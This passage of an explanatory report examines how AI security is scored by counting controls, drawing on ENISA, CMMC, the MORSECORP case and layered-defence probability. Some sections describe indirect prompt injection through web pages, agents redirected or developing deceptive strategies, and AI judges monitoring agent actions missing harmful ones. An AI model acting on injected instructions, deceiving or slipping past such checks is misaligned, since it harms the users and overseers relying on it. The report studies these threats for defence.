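Splitting a control that is in place into several entries raises coverage unless it was already 100%, and splitting a missing control lowers coverage unless it was zero. For example, the entry on staff training, which the assistant has in place, covers four topics. Listing them separately would raise the assistant's coverage from 9/24 (37.5%) to 12/27 (44%). The entry on controlling data, which is missing, describes five checks. Listing those separately in both places where the entry appears would lower coverage to 9/32 (28%). An owner who can choose between catalogues therefore has a reason to prefer one that goes into more detail about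 the controls already in place.

New editions of a control catalogue have the same effect over time. digiworld.news' *Extending CIS controls to AI, Agent, and MCP environments* reports that the Center for Internet Security, which publishes a widely used set of security controls, has added three companion guides for AI, covering language models, agents and the protocol that connects models to outside tools. Suppose a new edition of the assistant's catalogue added six applicable controls and the developers had implemented none of them. Coverage of the applicable list would fall from 9/9 to 9/15, or 60%, and the vulnerability rating would rise from low to substantial. The assistant would be no easier to attack than before, although the new score might well describe it better.

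An assessor can separate such changes from real ones by recording the catalogue's edition and, when it changes, scoring the system on both the old list and the new one. The difference between those two scores comes from the catalogue. Any later change in the score on the new list comes from the controls, provided the assessor keeps the same rules for relevance and evidence.

### Attacks that the 2021 catalogue doesn't describe

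ENISA published its catalogue in December 2021, before language models came into wide public use. It describes evasion as a small change to an input that produces a large change in the output, like an optical illusion for the algorithm. Its example is an image projected onto a house that makes a self-driving car brake.

In the fact-checking assistant, an attacker can publish a web page containing hidden instructions and wait for Match to Other Articles to read it. This is indirect prompt injection, and the catalogue has no entry for it. Tsalapati and colleagues mention it under evasion, with a likelihood of once a year, and again under poisoning, with a likelihood of more than once a year. The heading also determines which controls count. The assistant has at most one of the nine controls listed for evasion and five of the thirteen listed for poisoning. Neither list was written for this attack,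 and the counts don't show whether any available control reliably stops it.

The study credits OWASP with introducing 17 threats for language models and agents in 2025 alone, and it names six newer threats as highly relevant to the assistant. One of the six is the prompt attack, in which a small change to the wording leads to a misleading answer. Others involve systems in which several AI agents work together. An attacker may exploit the trust between agents or redirect an agent towards a different goal. A false statement from one part of the system can also spread through the rest, with each step treating it as established.

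Two of the six threats fit especially badly into a catalogue of controls on models and data. Attackers can exploit journalists' limited attention by overwhelming those who are supposed to review the system's output. An agent may also develop a harmful or deceptive strategy of its own, with no attacker involved. The 2021 catalogue covers failures and human mistakes, but it has no list of controls for either of these threats, so an assessor would have nothing to count.

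A threat missing from the catalogue is worse for the assessment than a threat with no controls in place. AI_TAF gives a threat with no controls the highest vulnerability level, so the owner at least sees a warning. An assessor who follows the catalogue never rates a missing threat, and the record looks the same as if the threat didn't exist. An assessor can add the threat by hand, write "no listed controls" and rate it by testing or judgment, but then the vulnerability level no longer comes from a count.

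*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for security standards to cover what is new about agents: whether they stick to their assigned task, what limits apply to their actions and how they communicate with each other. It also calls for standards to define adequate protection for each component in its context. Longer catalogues of controls could meet the first need but not the second, because a list of recommended controls doesn't show how many of them are enough.

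Tsalapati and colleagues plan to compare their controls with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, OWASP's 2025 list for language models and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The comparison should reveal threats that one catalogue includes and another leaves out, but it can't reveal a threat that is missing from all of them.

### How an audit counted gaps in three standards

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports an audit of NIST's framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The audit found 136 security concerns and concluded that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The audit's counting method doesn't support the inference that the framework deals with only 31% of the risks.

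Five researchers read the three documents line by line and recorded a concern wherever a recommendation, followed as written, could weaken security. If one phrase raised several issues, they logged each separately, so the total depends on how finely they divided the issues. The researchers agreed closely, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Four industry experts then reviewed some of the concerns, mainly the more serious ones, and at least three had to agree before the researchers kept a finding.

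The percentage comes from this formula:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns

The formula counts only faults in the document and leaves out what the framework handles well, so the result can't show what share of risks the framework addresses. A standard whose only fault was serious would have a gap of 100%. If the researchers also found nine trivial faults, the gap would fall to 10%, and the standard would look better for having more faults.

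The published counts don't produce the published percentages either. For NIST's framework, the audit lists 49 serious concerns out of 78, which is 62.8%. The published 69.23% would require 54. The ICO toolkit's counts give 63.3% instead of 80%, and ALTAI's give 60.7% instead of 75%. The cause may be a single cell in the risk table, which rates a concern as medium if it is "likely" and has the second-lowest severity. The rule given with the formula rates the same concern as high. Four or five such concerns in each document would explain all three differences. The discussion section gives another figure for NIST, 56.41%.

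Another of the audit's measures depends only on how many root causes the concerns fall under. The researchers sorted the concerns by root cause, calculated each cause's share of the total risk and averaged the shares. The shares add up to 1, so the average is 0.25 with four causes and 0.33 with three. NIST's framework and the ICO toolkit have concerns under all four causes and score 0.25. ALTAI has concerns under three and scores 0.33. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* describes the higher score as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are more concentrated, but the score would be 0.33 however the risk was spread among the three causes.

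In *Security-First AI Governance*, a set of workshop slides, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) summarise the results as 60–80% of high-risk issues left unaddressed. This changes the denominator from all concerns to serious ones. Under the formula, every serious concern counts as unaddressed, so the share of high-risk issues left unaddressed would always be 100%. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that their expert panel was small and that they analysed written frameworks, not how organisations apply them. They also accept that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI weren't designed as security standards, but object that organisations use them that way.

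The individual concerns are more useful than the percentages. According to the audit, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and calls for "regular tracking" without specifying how often or by what method. An assessor who counts controls would have trouble with both, because almost any limit or schedule could pass as "in place". All three documents also give little practical guidance on checking third parties. NIST's framework calls for organisations to monitor their vendors, but the audit found no clear techniques for doing so. The developers of the fact-checking assistant would need that guidance to turn their 15 inapplicable entries into questions for Groq.

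## US defence contractors: weights, mandatory controls and false scores

The US Department of Defense, which also uses the name Department of War, scores all its contractors against one list of 110 controls and sets how many points they lose for each missing control. The list is NIST's SP 800-171, written for companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified. NIST calls the controls "requirements". Contractors must meet all 110 for Level 2 of the department's three-level certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

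Nothing on the list is specific to AI. But a December 2025 law requires the department to write security rules for the AI it buys and base them on existing frameworks such as CMMC.

### From 110 points to −203

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet. These values are from the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

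| Points lost | Requirements | Expected effect if unmet | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | significant exploitation of the network, or theft of protected information | limit access to authorised users |
| 3 | 14 | specific and confined | encrypt protected information on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | limited or indirect | lock a session after a period of inactivity |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | depends on how much is in place | multi-factor authentication |
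| none | 1 | the assessor can't complete the assessment | keep a written system security plan |

A contractor that has the plan but meets no other requirement loses 42 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 313 points, which gives the minimum score of −203.

Only two requirements allow partial credit. A contractor loses 5 points if nobody uses multi-factor authentication and 3 if only remote and privileged users do. It loses 5 points if it has no encryption and 3 if it encrypts its data with a product that hasn't passed validation under the federal standard.

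The score is easy to mistake for the percentage of requirements met. A contractor that misses 22 requirements meets 80% of the list, but it scores 0 if each missed requirement is worth five points and 88 if each is worth one.

### Requirements that can't wait

A contractor with a few gaps can receive a conditional status if it lists them in a plan of action and closes them later. Under the Level 2 rules in eCFR, this is possible only if:

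- the score divided by 110 is at least 0.8, which means 88 points or more
- every postponed requirement is worth 1 point, except that a contractor may postpone validation of encryption it already uses, which costs 3
- none of the gaps is among six named requirements

The six mandatory controls are the system security plan, control of connections to external systems, control of what goes on public systems, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of keys and other access devices. The plan has no point value, and the other five are worth only 1 point each. Those five are also among the basic safeguards in a separate federal purchasing rule, which is probably why contractors can't postpone them.

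The table compares six invented contractors. "Minor" means worth 1 point and allowed in a plan of action.

| Unmet requirements | Coverage | Score | Conditional status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minor ones | 90.9% | 100 | yes |
| 10 worth 5 points each | 90.9% | 60 | no |
| 22 minor ones | 80% | 88 | yes |
| 23 minor ones | 79.1% | 87 | no |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities (5 points) | 99.1% | 105 | no |
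| Escorts for visitors (1 point) | 99.1% | 109 | no |

The first two contractors have the same coverage, and both would fall in AI_TAF's low-vulnerability band. But the first might lack session locks and limits on failed log-ins, while the second might have no audit logs, no protection against malicious software and no way to verify its users' identities. Under the weights, their scores differ by 40 points.

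For the certification decision, however, the mandatory requirements matter much more than the weights. A contractor must fully meet 63 mandatory requirements out of 110 to get even conditional status. The other 47 are 46 minor requirements and encryption, which must at least be in use. Once a contractor meets the mandatory requirements, almost every remaining gap deducts one point, so the 88-point threshold is close to a plain count of requirements met, with a cut-off at 80%. If missing a five-point requirement deducted 50 points instead, the same contractors would qualify. The decision therefore avoids a weakness of AI_TAF's multiplied score, which can rank threats differently when someone renumbers the levels.

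AI_TAF could use a similar rule. With five of the six controls listed against data poisoning, the shop's chatbot would have 83% coverage and low vulnerability, even if the missing control were data validation. An assessor could make data validation mandatory and rate vulnerability as at least high whenever it is missing. But somebody has to know which controls are indispensable. A yes-or-no rule also doesn't distinguish small shortfalls from large ones, since a contractor scoring 109 and one scoring −142 both fail.

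### Where the weights come from

The department set the weights by its own judgment, because NIST doesn't rank the requirements. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* reproduces the methodology that the department adopted in June 2020, before CMMC took over the same values. The methodology bases each weight on how failing to meet the requirement would affect the system and its information. It explains the classes with examples but cites no incident data or tests, so the weights still need to be checked against records of actual breaches.

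One of those examples shows a limit of adding up points. According to the methodology, failure to restrict access to authorised users "renders all the other Access Control requirements ineffective". Yet a contractor with only that gap loses 5 points and scores 105. If it also lost the 49 points for the other 21 access control requirements, it would score 56.

The sizes of the weights are also debatable. A contractor missing one five-point requirement scores 105, and one missing eight one-point requirements scores 102. If the department had chosen 10 points for the top class instead of 5, the first contractor would score 100 and rank below the second. The published reasons support weighting some requirements more heavily than others, but they do not establish that one gap in the top class is exactly as bad as five in the bottom class.

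The weights also don't reflect how strong a control is. Any solution that meets a requirement is acceptable, and the methodology expressly avoids comparing solutions. The weights don't vary with the contractor's work either. For higher-stakes work, CMMC adds requirements instead. Level 3 has 24 more, worth 1 point each, and a contractor needs a perfect Level 2 score before starting the Level 3 assessment.

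### MORSECORP: 104 reported, −142 found

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142. The company didn't correct the department's register until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it about its cybersecurity. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025). The settlement ended a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement.

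The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the consultant found only 22% of the controls in place, or about 24 of the 110. This is compatible with the score, because a contractor that meets 24 requirements, including the security plan, can score anything from −180 to −88, depending on which ones it meets.

A plain count of controls would have been just as false, because neither weights nor a plain count can correct for a contractor that claims controls it doesn't have. A score of 104 means that between two and six requirements are unmet, so MORSECORP was in effect reporting coverage of at least 94.5%. On AI_TAF's bands, its vulnerability would have appeared low when it was high.

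MORSECORP admitted less than the government alleged. The government alleged that the company claimed payment while knowing that it hadn't met its contracts' cybersecurity requirements. The company admitted that it had not fully implemented all the controls between January 2018 and February 2023, that the gaps included some five-point and three-point controls, and that it left the score of 104 in place after the consultant's warning. The admissions don't establish what the company believed in January 2021, and they don't include a recalculated score for that month. An honest score of 104 would still be hard to believe, because the score would have had to fall by 246 points in 18 months.

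None of the admitted facts concerns a breach, so they give no evidence that a company scoring −142 is easier to break into than one scoring 104. They do show an advantage of using a fixed list of controls with fixed values, because an outsider could redo the calculation and contradict the company's number. If a contractor had described its security only as "good", that claim would have been much harder to disprove.

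MORSECORP's later scores all came from third parties: 57 in June 2023, 82 that October and 110 in May 2024. The register went straight from 104 to 57, so the −142 never appeared in it. The register holds only the total, so an official reading it could not tell how many requirements were unmet. A contractor with a score of 57 could have as few as 11 or as many as 51.

MORSECORP also used another company to host its email without making sure that the host met security requirements equivalent to the government's baseline for cloud services. Under CMMC, a contractor can't drop a control because a supplier operates it. A cloud provider that handles protected information must meet the government's cloud requirements, and the assessor examines other suppliers' services as part of the contractor's assessment. Under these rules, the developers of the fact-checking assistant would have had to obtain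 evidence from Groq instead of marking 15 controls as not applicable.

### Who does the assessing

The 2020 methodology uses the same points for every assessment but attaches a confidence level to the result. A contractor's self-assessment gets low confidence. Confidence is medium if trained department staff review the security plan, and high if they also check evidence such as recent scan results or watch the contractor demonstrate its multi-factor authentication. The department therefore never had more than low confidence in MORSECORP's 104. The score could still have counted as current until January 2024, because self-assessments are normally valid for three years.

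CMMC was supposed to reduce this reliance on self-assessment. From November 2026, its second phase would have required many contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited private firm. The Department of War suspended that phase on 13 July 2026 and set up a task force to reform the programme. According to Byte Back (2026), officials also told contracting staff to remove requirements for outside assessments from solicitations. Contractors must still assess themselves.

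One reason was that more than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed an assessment, far more than the accredited firms could handle, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already found that the department hadn't documented how it would deal with a shortage of private assessors.

Cost was another concern, especially for small companies. The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants a more dynamic programme that relies less on assessments made at a single point in time. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for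 DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The MORSECORP case is a good reason for outside checks, but one case can't establish how common inflated scores are, and this one is known only because somebody sued. The department still assesses some contractors itself. If it assessed a random sample and published the average gap between reported and verified scores, it could judge how useful outside assessment is without assessing all 100,000 contractors.

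### What counts as implemented

Under CMMC, a requirement is met only if evidence supports every applicable part of it, and drafts and unapproved policies don't count as evidence. A contractor can still score a perfect 110 with known gaps. A permanent exception counts as met if the security plan describes it. A temporary deficiency, such as an encryption product losing its certification after a software update, also counts as met if the contractor is properly working to fix it.

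Under the third exception, a requirement that doesn't apply also counts as met. This is more generous than leaving it out. Suppose the fact-checking assistant had six of its nine applicable controls. Leaving out the 15 inapplicable ones gives 6/9, or 67%, which is medium vulnerability. Counting them as met gives 21/24, or 87.5%, which is low vulnerability. The effect is small when few requirements are inapplicable, as with a contractor that has no public-facing systems, but it would badly distort a score for AI built on someone else's model.

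MTSI's *Adaptive AI Risk & Assurance Framework Assessment Checklist* (AAIRAF) applies a different rule to AI in settings such as weapon systems and medical devices. For each item, the assessor answers yes, partial, no or not applicable, and records the evidence. "Yes" means the control is both fully implemented and effective, which is more than most control counts require. "Partial" covers both a control that is half installed and one that is fully installed but faulty, although the owner would need to fix each differently. "Not applicable" requires a justification.

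Assessors may also enter a decimal such as 0.2 for "quantitative risk values". The instructions don't make clear whether 0.2 means a fifth of the control is in place or a fifth of the risk remains, which are nearly opposite results.

Some of the checklist's references could also lead an assessor to the wrong evidence. The checklist links ethics boards and human override of AI decisions to control PS-3, which it labels "Privacy Planning". In NIST's catalogue, PS-3 is personnel screening, so an assessor who looked it up might ask for background checks.

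*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* relies on its pass-or-fail tests instead of an assessor's answers. A control should be adequate for the risk, effective according to operational evidence, and sustainable without excessive cost or manual work. Repeating the tests on a schedule, or whenever something changes, would reveal a broken control long before a score expired after three years.

The next table applies these rules to an invented AI system with ten controls. Four appear fully in place, four are partly in place, one is missing and one doesn't apply. Tests show one of the first four doesn't work well enough, but the CMMC assessor hasn't seen those tests. AAIRAF and TAIP don't produce AI_TAF levels, so the comparison assumes the assessor drops the inapplicable control and uses the repaired bands.

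| Rule | Calculation | Coverage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC: no credit for partial, full credit for not applicable | (4 + 1) / 10 | 50% | substantial |
| AAIRAF, with 0.5 for each partial | (3 + 2.5) / 9 | 61% | medium |
| AAIRAF, with 0.2 for each partial | (3 + 1) / 9 | 44% | substantial |
| TAIP: credit only for controls that pass a test | 3 / 9 | 33% | high |

Partial credit makes the largest difference here and is also the hardest part to justify. CMMC allows it for only two requirements and defines what qualifies, so two assessors should deduct the same points. Letting assessors choose a partial score for any item reflects unfinished work more accurately, but it encourages the owner to argue for a higher score on every item.

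TAIP's designers also reviewed 13 earlier frameworks for auditing AI. They gave credit only for explicit, verifiable material, so advice to keep a risk register scored lower than a defined structure for one. They scored governance, operations and audit separately, and a high score in one couldn't offset a low score in another, much as other controls can't make up for a missing mandatory one. None of the 13 was ready for continuous assurance in all three areas. TAIP was rated ready, but its designers had built the benchmark and applied it to their own framework, so this too was a self-assessment, which is easier to dispute than a test.

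### An AI security framework built on CMMC

Section 1513 of the US defence policy act for fiscal 2026 makes this scoring system relevant to AI companies. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI the department acquires, including model weights, training data and source code. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, and its strictness must be proportional to the risk. As far as feasible, it must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend the department's existing frameworks, including CMMC. The department must then require its AI contractors to follow it.

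A companion provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for AI systems used inside the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. That update need not be public, and the department doesn't appear to have published a framework by early December 2026. CMMC grew out of a provision in the act for fiscal 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finalise. Outside assessments are suspended, so an extension of CMMC would for now rely mainly on contractors' own scores. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate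 bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

The department can't reuse the existing score as it is. The 110 requirements mostly protect the confidentiality of information, and none of them deals with poisoned training data or manipulated prompts, so a contractor could score 110 and have no defence against either. The requirements would still help against some threats to AI, because limiting access and monitoring network traffic also make a model's weights harder to steal.

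New AI requirements would also need point values. Under the 2020 methodology, the department would assign them by the existing criteria, which reserve 5 points for gaps that could lead to exploitation of the network or theft of protected information. Poisoned data could make a model misidentify vehicles in satellite images without either of these happening. A control against poisoning could therefore easily end up in the one-point class, where a contractor may postpone it. To prevent that, the department would have to add wrong or manipulated outputs to the harms that justify 5 points, or put the control on the list of requirements that contractors can't postpone.

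Section 1513 also calls for metrics of progress and effectiveness. A points total can show progress through the list of controls, but the department would need results from attacks on the AI systems themselves to measure effectiveness.

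## Two calculated systems: unequal and overlapping controls

US defence contractors lose points for missing controls according to the department's judgment of how much each control matters. An assessor who knew what share of attacks each control stops could calculate how well a count of controls reflects the protection they provide. In an invented example, a catalogue lists five controls against one threat, and the controls stop 90%, 50%, 10%, 10% and 10% of attacks. System A has only the first control, and system B has the other four.

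| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in place | 90% | 50%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Coverage | 20% | 80% |
| Level on AI_TAF's repaired bands | high | medium |
| Attacks that succeed | 10% | 36% |

B has four times A's coverage but lets through more than three times as many attacks. With a threat level of 5 and an impact level of 4, AI_TAF would give A a risk score of 80 (very high) and B a score of 40 (medium). An owner of both systems who followed the scores would mistakenly work on A first.

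### The formula for controls in sequence

An attack succeeds only if it gets past every control. Let eᵢ be the share of attacks that control i stops. If the controls fail independently, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more or less likely, the share of attacks that succeed is

P = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₖ)

This gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3645, or about 36%, for B. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for layered defences and remarks that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth".

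P is a rate per attack, and attackers can try again. If ten attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 65% for A and 99% for B. Attackers who learn from their failures would do better.

The same five controls show how little a coverage figure can reveal about P.

| Controls in place | Coverage | Attacks that succeed, strongest choice | Attacks that succeed, weakest choice |
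|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 40% | 5% | 81% |
| 3 | 60% | 4.5% | 73% |
| 4 | 80% | 4.1% | 36% |
| 5 | 100% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

At 60% coverage, the success rate could range from 4.5% to 73%. The value of the missing controls also varies. B needs one more control to reduce its success rate from 36% to 3.6%, while A needs four more to go from 10% to 3.6%.

### When a count gives the right order

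If every control stops the same share of attacks, P depends only on the number of controls, so counting them always ranks systems correctly. With five controls that each stop half of all attacks, the success rate falls from 100% to 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.3% and 3.1%. The first control lowers the rate by 50 percentage points and the fifth by only about 3, although each adds 20 points of coverage.

The controls don't have to be identical. If each of the five stops between 40% and 50% of attacks, more controls always means fewer successful attacks, because the two strongest together let through at least 25% and the three weakest together let through at most 22%. But if the three weakest stopped only 30% each, they would let through 34%, and a system with the two strongest could be safer despite its lower coverage.

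When controls differ more than this, a weighted count can still work. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P = −ln(1 − e₁) − ln(1 − e₂) − … − ln(1 − eₖ)

A control should therefore get −ln(1 − e) points. That is 2.30 for the control that stops 90% of attacks, 0.69 for the one that stops 50% and 0.11 for each of the others. With these weights, A has 70% of the available points and B has 30%, which is the right order. Weights of 5, 3 and 1, like those for defence contractors, would still put B ahead by 6 points to 5, because they make the strongest control worth only five of the weakest when it should be worth about 22.

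### Controls that fail together

Two filters that each stop 90% of attacks together let through 1% if their failures are independent. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and 10% get through. If they never fail on the same attack, none get through. The share of controls in place and each filter's own test result are the same in all three cases.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such overlaps in checks that read an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database, and decide whether to allow it. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 test actions. Two AI models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their failures were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4%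 expected if their failures were independent. A count of controls would give each pair two points, although the two judges together let through four times as many harmful actions as the judge and rules did.

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would perform as well as each pair. Pairs of judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules paired with one judge were equivalent to about 1.8 to 2.1. The figures come from fixed test sets, without an attacker who adapts to the checks, so they don't show that rules and a judge would stay independent under a determined attack.

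A control's own success rate can also be a poor guide to what it adds. Yang added a pack for cloud services to the rules, which reduced the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals to a human counted as misses. The pack stopped none of the harmful actions that three judges together had missed, whichever three were used. A crude blocklist stopped a few of those actions, although it missed 86% of harmful actions overall. An assessor who tests controls one at a time would prefer the pack to the blocklist, even for a system that already has three judges.

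Failures can coincide because some attacks are hard for every control, or because the controls share a weakness. Yang couldn't reliably separate the two causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that the problem is older than AI. Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same in programs written by twelve AI models. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

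A single event can also disable several controls at once. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes a US bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, so a checklist completed before take-off would have shown 100% coverage. The fall disengaged one mechanism, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only the last prevented a detonation.

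Shared causes put a limit on what extra controls can achieve. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a failure probability of one in ten billion for a set of protections that each fail one time in ten, provided they fail independently. That takes ten protections. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a faulty update switches off all ten. The probability that an attack succeeds is then

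0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ

where n is the number of protections. It is 1.1% with three and 1.0% with ten. The last seven raise coverage from 30% to 100% and make almost no difference, whereas preventing the faulty update would make a very large one.

### An unprotected route

The product formula assumes that every attack has to get past every control. Suppose the shop's chatbot learns from customer reviews, suppliers' product files and past chats. The catalogue lists one control for each source, and the shop has fully effective controls on the first two. Coverage is 67%, which is medium vulnerability in AI_TAF. If accidental errors are equally common in all three sources, the shop stops 67% of them, which matches its coverage. But an attacker can choose to poison the past chats, which the shop doesn't protect.

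An attacker who picks the easiest route has a success rate equal to the highest P of any route, so the placement of controls matters as well as their number. Suppose there are three sources, each with three possible controls that independently stop half of the attacks, and the shop can afford six of the nine, which is 67% coverage. If it puts two on each source, the attacker's success rate is 25%. If it puts all six on two of the sources, the third has no controls and the attacker's success rate there is 100%.

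Routes also pass through several stages of a system. The 2026 survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes protections at different stages as complements rather than substitutes. For example, limits on what an agent may do can't fully neutralise poisoned information it has already taken in. As with the two kinds of manipulation, a pooled count could hide a stage that has no controls.

### Models that follow the attacker's path

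Attack-path models replace the list of controls with a map of how an attacker could move through a system. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a NIST report, describes one kind. Each step on the map has preconditions, such as access to a server, and a probability of success once the attacker has met them. In the report's example, an attacker must first take over a web server, with a probability of 0.2, and then use it to reach a database, with a probability of 0.6. The overall probability of reaching the database is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

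Singhal and Ou then add staff computers to the network. An attacker might lure an employee to a malicious website (0.8), take over the computer through its browser (0.9) and then attack the database (0.6). Multiplying these figures gives 0.43, more than three times the risk of the first route, although the web server and the database are no weaker than before. The model also shows that both routes end with the attack on the database, so a control there helps against both, while a control on the web server leaves the easier route open.

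Singhal and Ou derive some of these probabilities by converting a three-level rating of attack complexity into 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and ask the tool's user to estimate others, such as how likely staff are to visit a malicious site. The 0.43 is therefore not a measured rate, though the map can expose an unprotected route even if the numbers are rough.

Spyderisk, an open-source tool from the University of Southampton, avoids precise probabilities. Phillips, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Knowledge-Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain how it works:

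- The assessor draws the system's assets and the links between them, and records the controls in place.
- The software matches this drawing against a library of 595 general threats, each with causes and effects.
- The effects of one threat can cause another, which produces chains through the system.
- The software works out likelihood levels along the chains and combines them with the impact on the assets that matter most.

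Surridge, Senior and Guthrie (2025), in *Cybersecurity*, set out the logic Spyderisk uses. If any one of several causes is enough to produce a result, the result gets the likelihood of the most likely cause. If a threat needs several conditions together, it gets the likelihood of the least likely one. Controls are grouped into control strategies, and a strategy counts only if all its controls are present. For example, a server's digital certificate protects against impostors only if the customer's software checks it. A coverage count would give half credit for the certificate alone, but Spyderisk gives none. A strategy can also create new threats, as passwords do because attackers can steal them.

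Phillips and colleagues tested the tool on a published account of an attack on a German steel mill. In their model, the attacker got from the office network to the plant network and took control of a furnace. The tool found 871 possible threats and 127 controls. Blocking connections between the two networks lowered the likelihood of losing control of the furnace from medium to low, on a scale where neighbouring levels are meant to differ by a factor of ten. If every control counted equally, this one would have added less than one percentage point of coverage.

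The most likely route in the model matched the published account, but the researchers had built the model from that account and filled in missing details themselves. The match therefore shows that the tool can reconstruct a known attack, but not whether it can predict a new one.

Spyderisk also simplifies how controls combine by using the least likely condition, which amounts to assuming that layers fail on the same attacks. Two barriers that each let through one attack in ten would be scored as letting through one in ten together, even if they were independent. This is cautious, but the tool is less cautious about individual controls, since it treats most control strategies as completely effective when present. An assessor using that default couldn't tell A's strong control from B's weak ones.

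The Southampton group is extending the tool to AI. Senior and Taylor's *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* describes a chain in which corrupted training data makes training unreliable, which produces faulty model parameters, an unreliable model and finally inaccurate predictions. Validating the model can break this chain before the last step. The same approach could link the fact-checking assistant's components, which its assessors rated separately. So far the extension focuses on accuracy and fairness in machine learning. Senior and Taylor plan to add more threats, controls and types of AI, and they report no comparison with actual AI failures.

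Drawing a system and checking the assumptions behind it is much more work for a single administrator than ticking a list. But the shop could get part of the benefit by listing every source its chatbot learns from and checking that each has at least one working control. In a doctoral thesis, Swann (2025) links a "box ticking" approach to security frameworks that don't show how controls and threats are connected, and proposes maps of these connections as a remedy.

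### The case for equal weights

Research on prediction offers a serious defence of giving every control the same weight, even though doing so looks crude. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared people's predictions with those of two kinds of formula. One added up the relevant measures with equal weights, and the other used the weights that best fitted past cases. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

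| Prediction | Data | People | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year graduate grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the people every time, and beat fitted weights in the two smaller studies. Dawes estimates that fitted weights start to do better at about 15 to 20 cases per measure. With fewer cases, they reflect chance patterns in the sample that don't recur. Collins, in *Model complexity*, explains this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are somewhat wrong, but they don't change from one small sample to the next. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that later research found equal weights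 are often superior.

Security controls meet the condition of scarce data. To fit weights for the eight controls against data poisoning, researchers would need 120 to 160 systems with known controls and outcomes, and more if successful attacks are rare. Controls also mostly affect risk in the same direction, as Dawes requires, because specialists choose them to reduce it. Exceptions include prompts that backfire and passwords that attackers can steal. Each control is either present or absent, so an assessor doesn't need to put controls on a common scale before adding them, as Dawes does with exam scores and grade averages.

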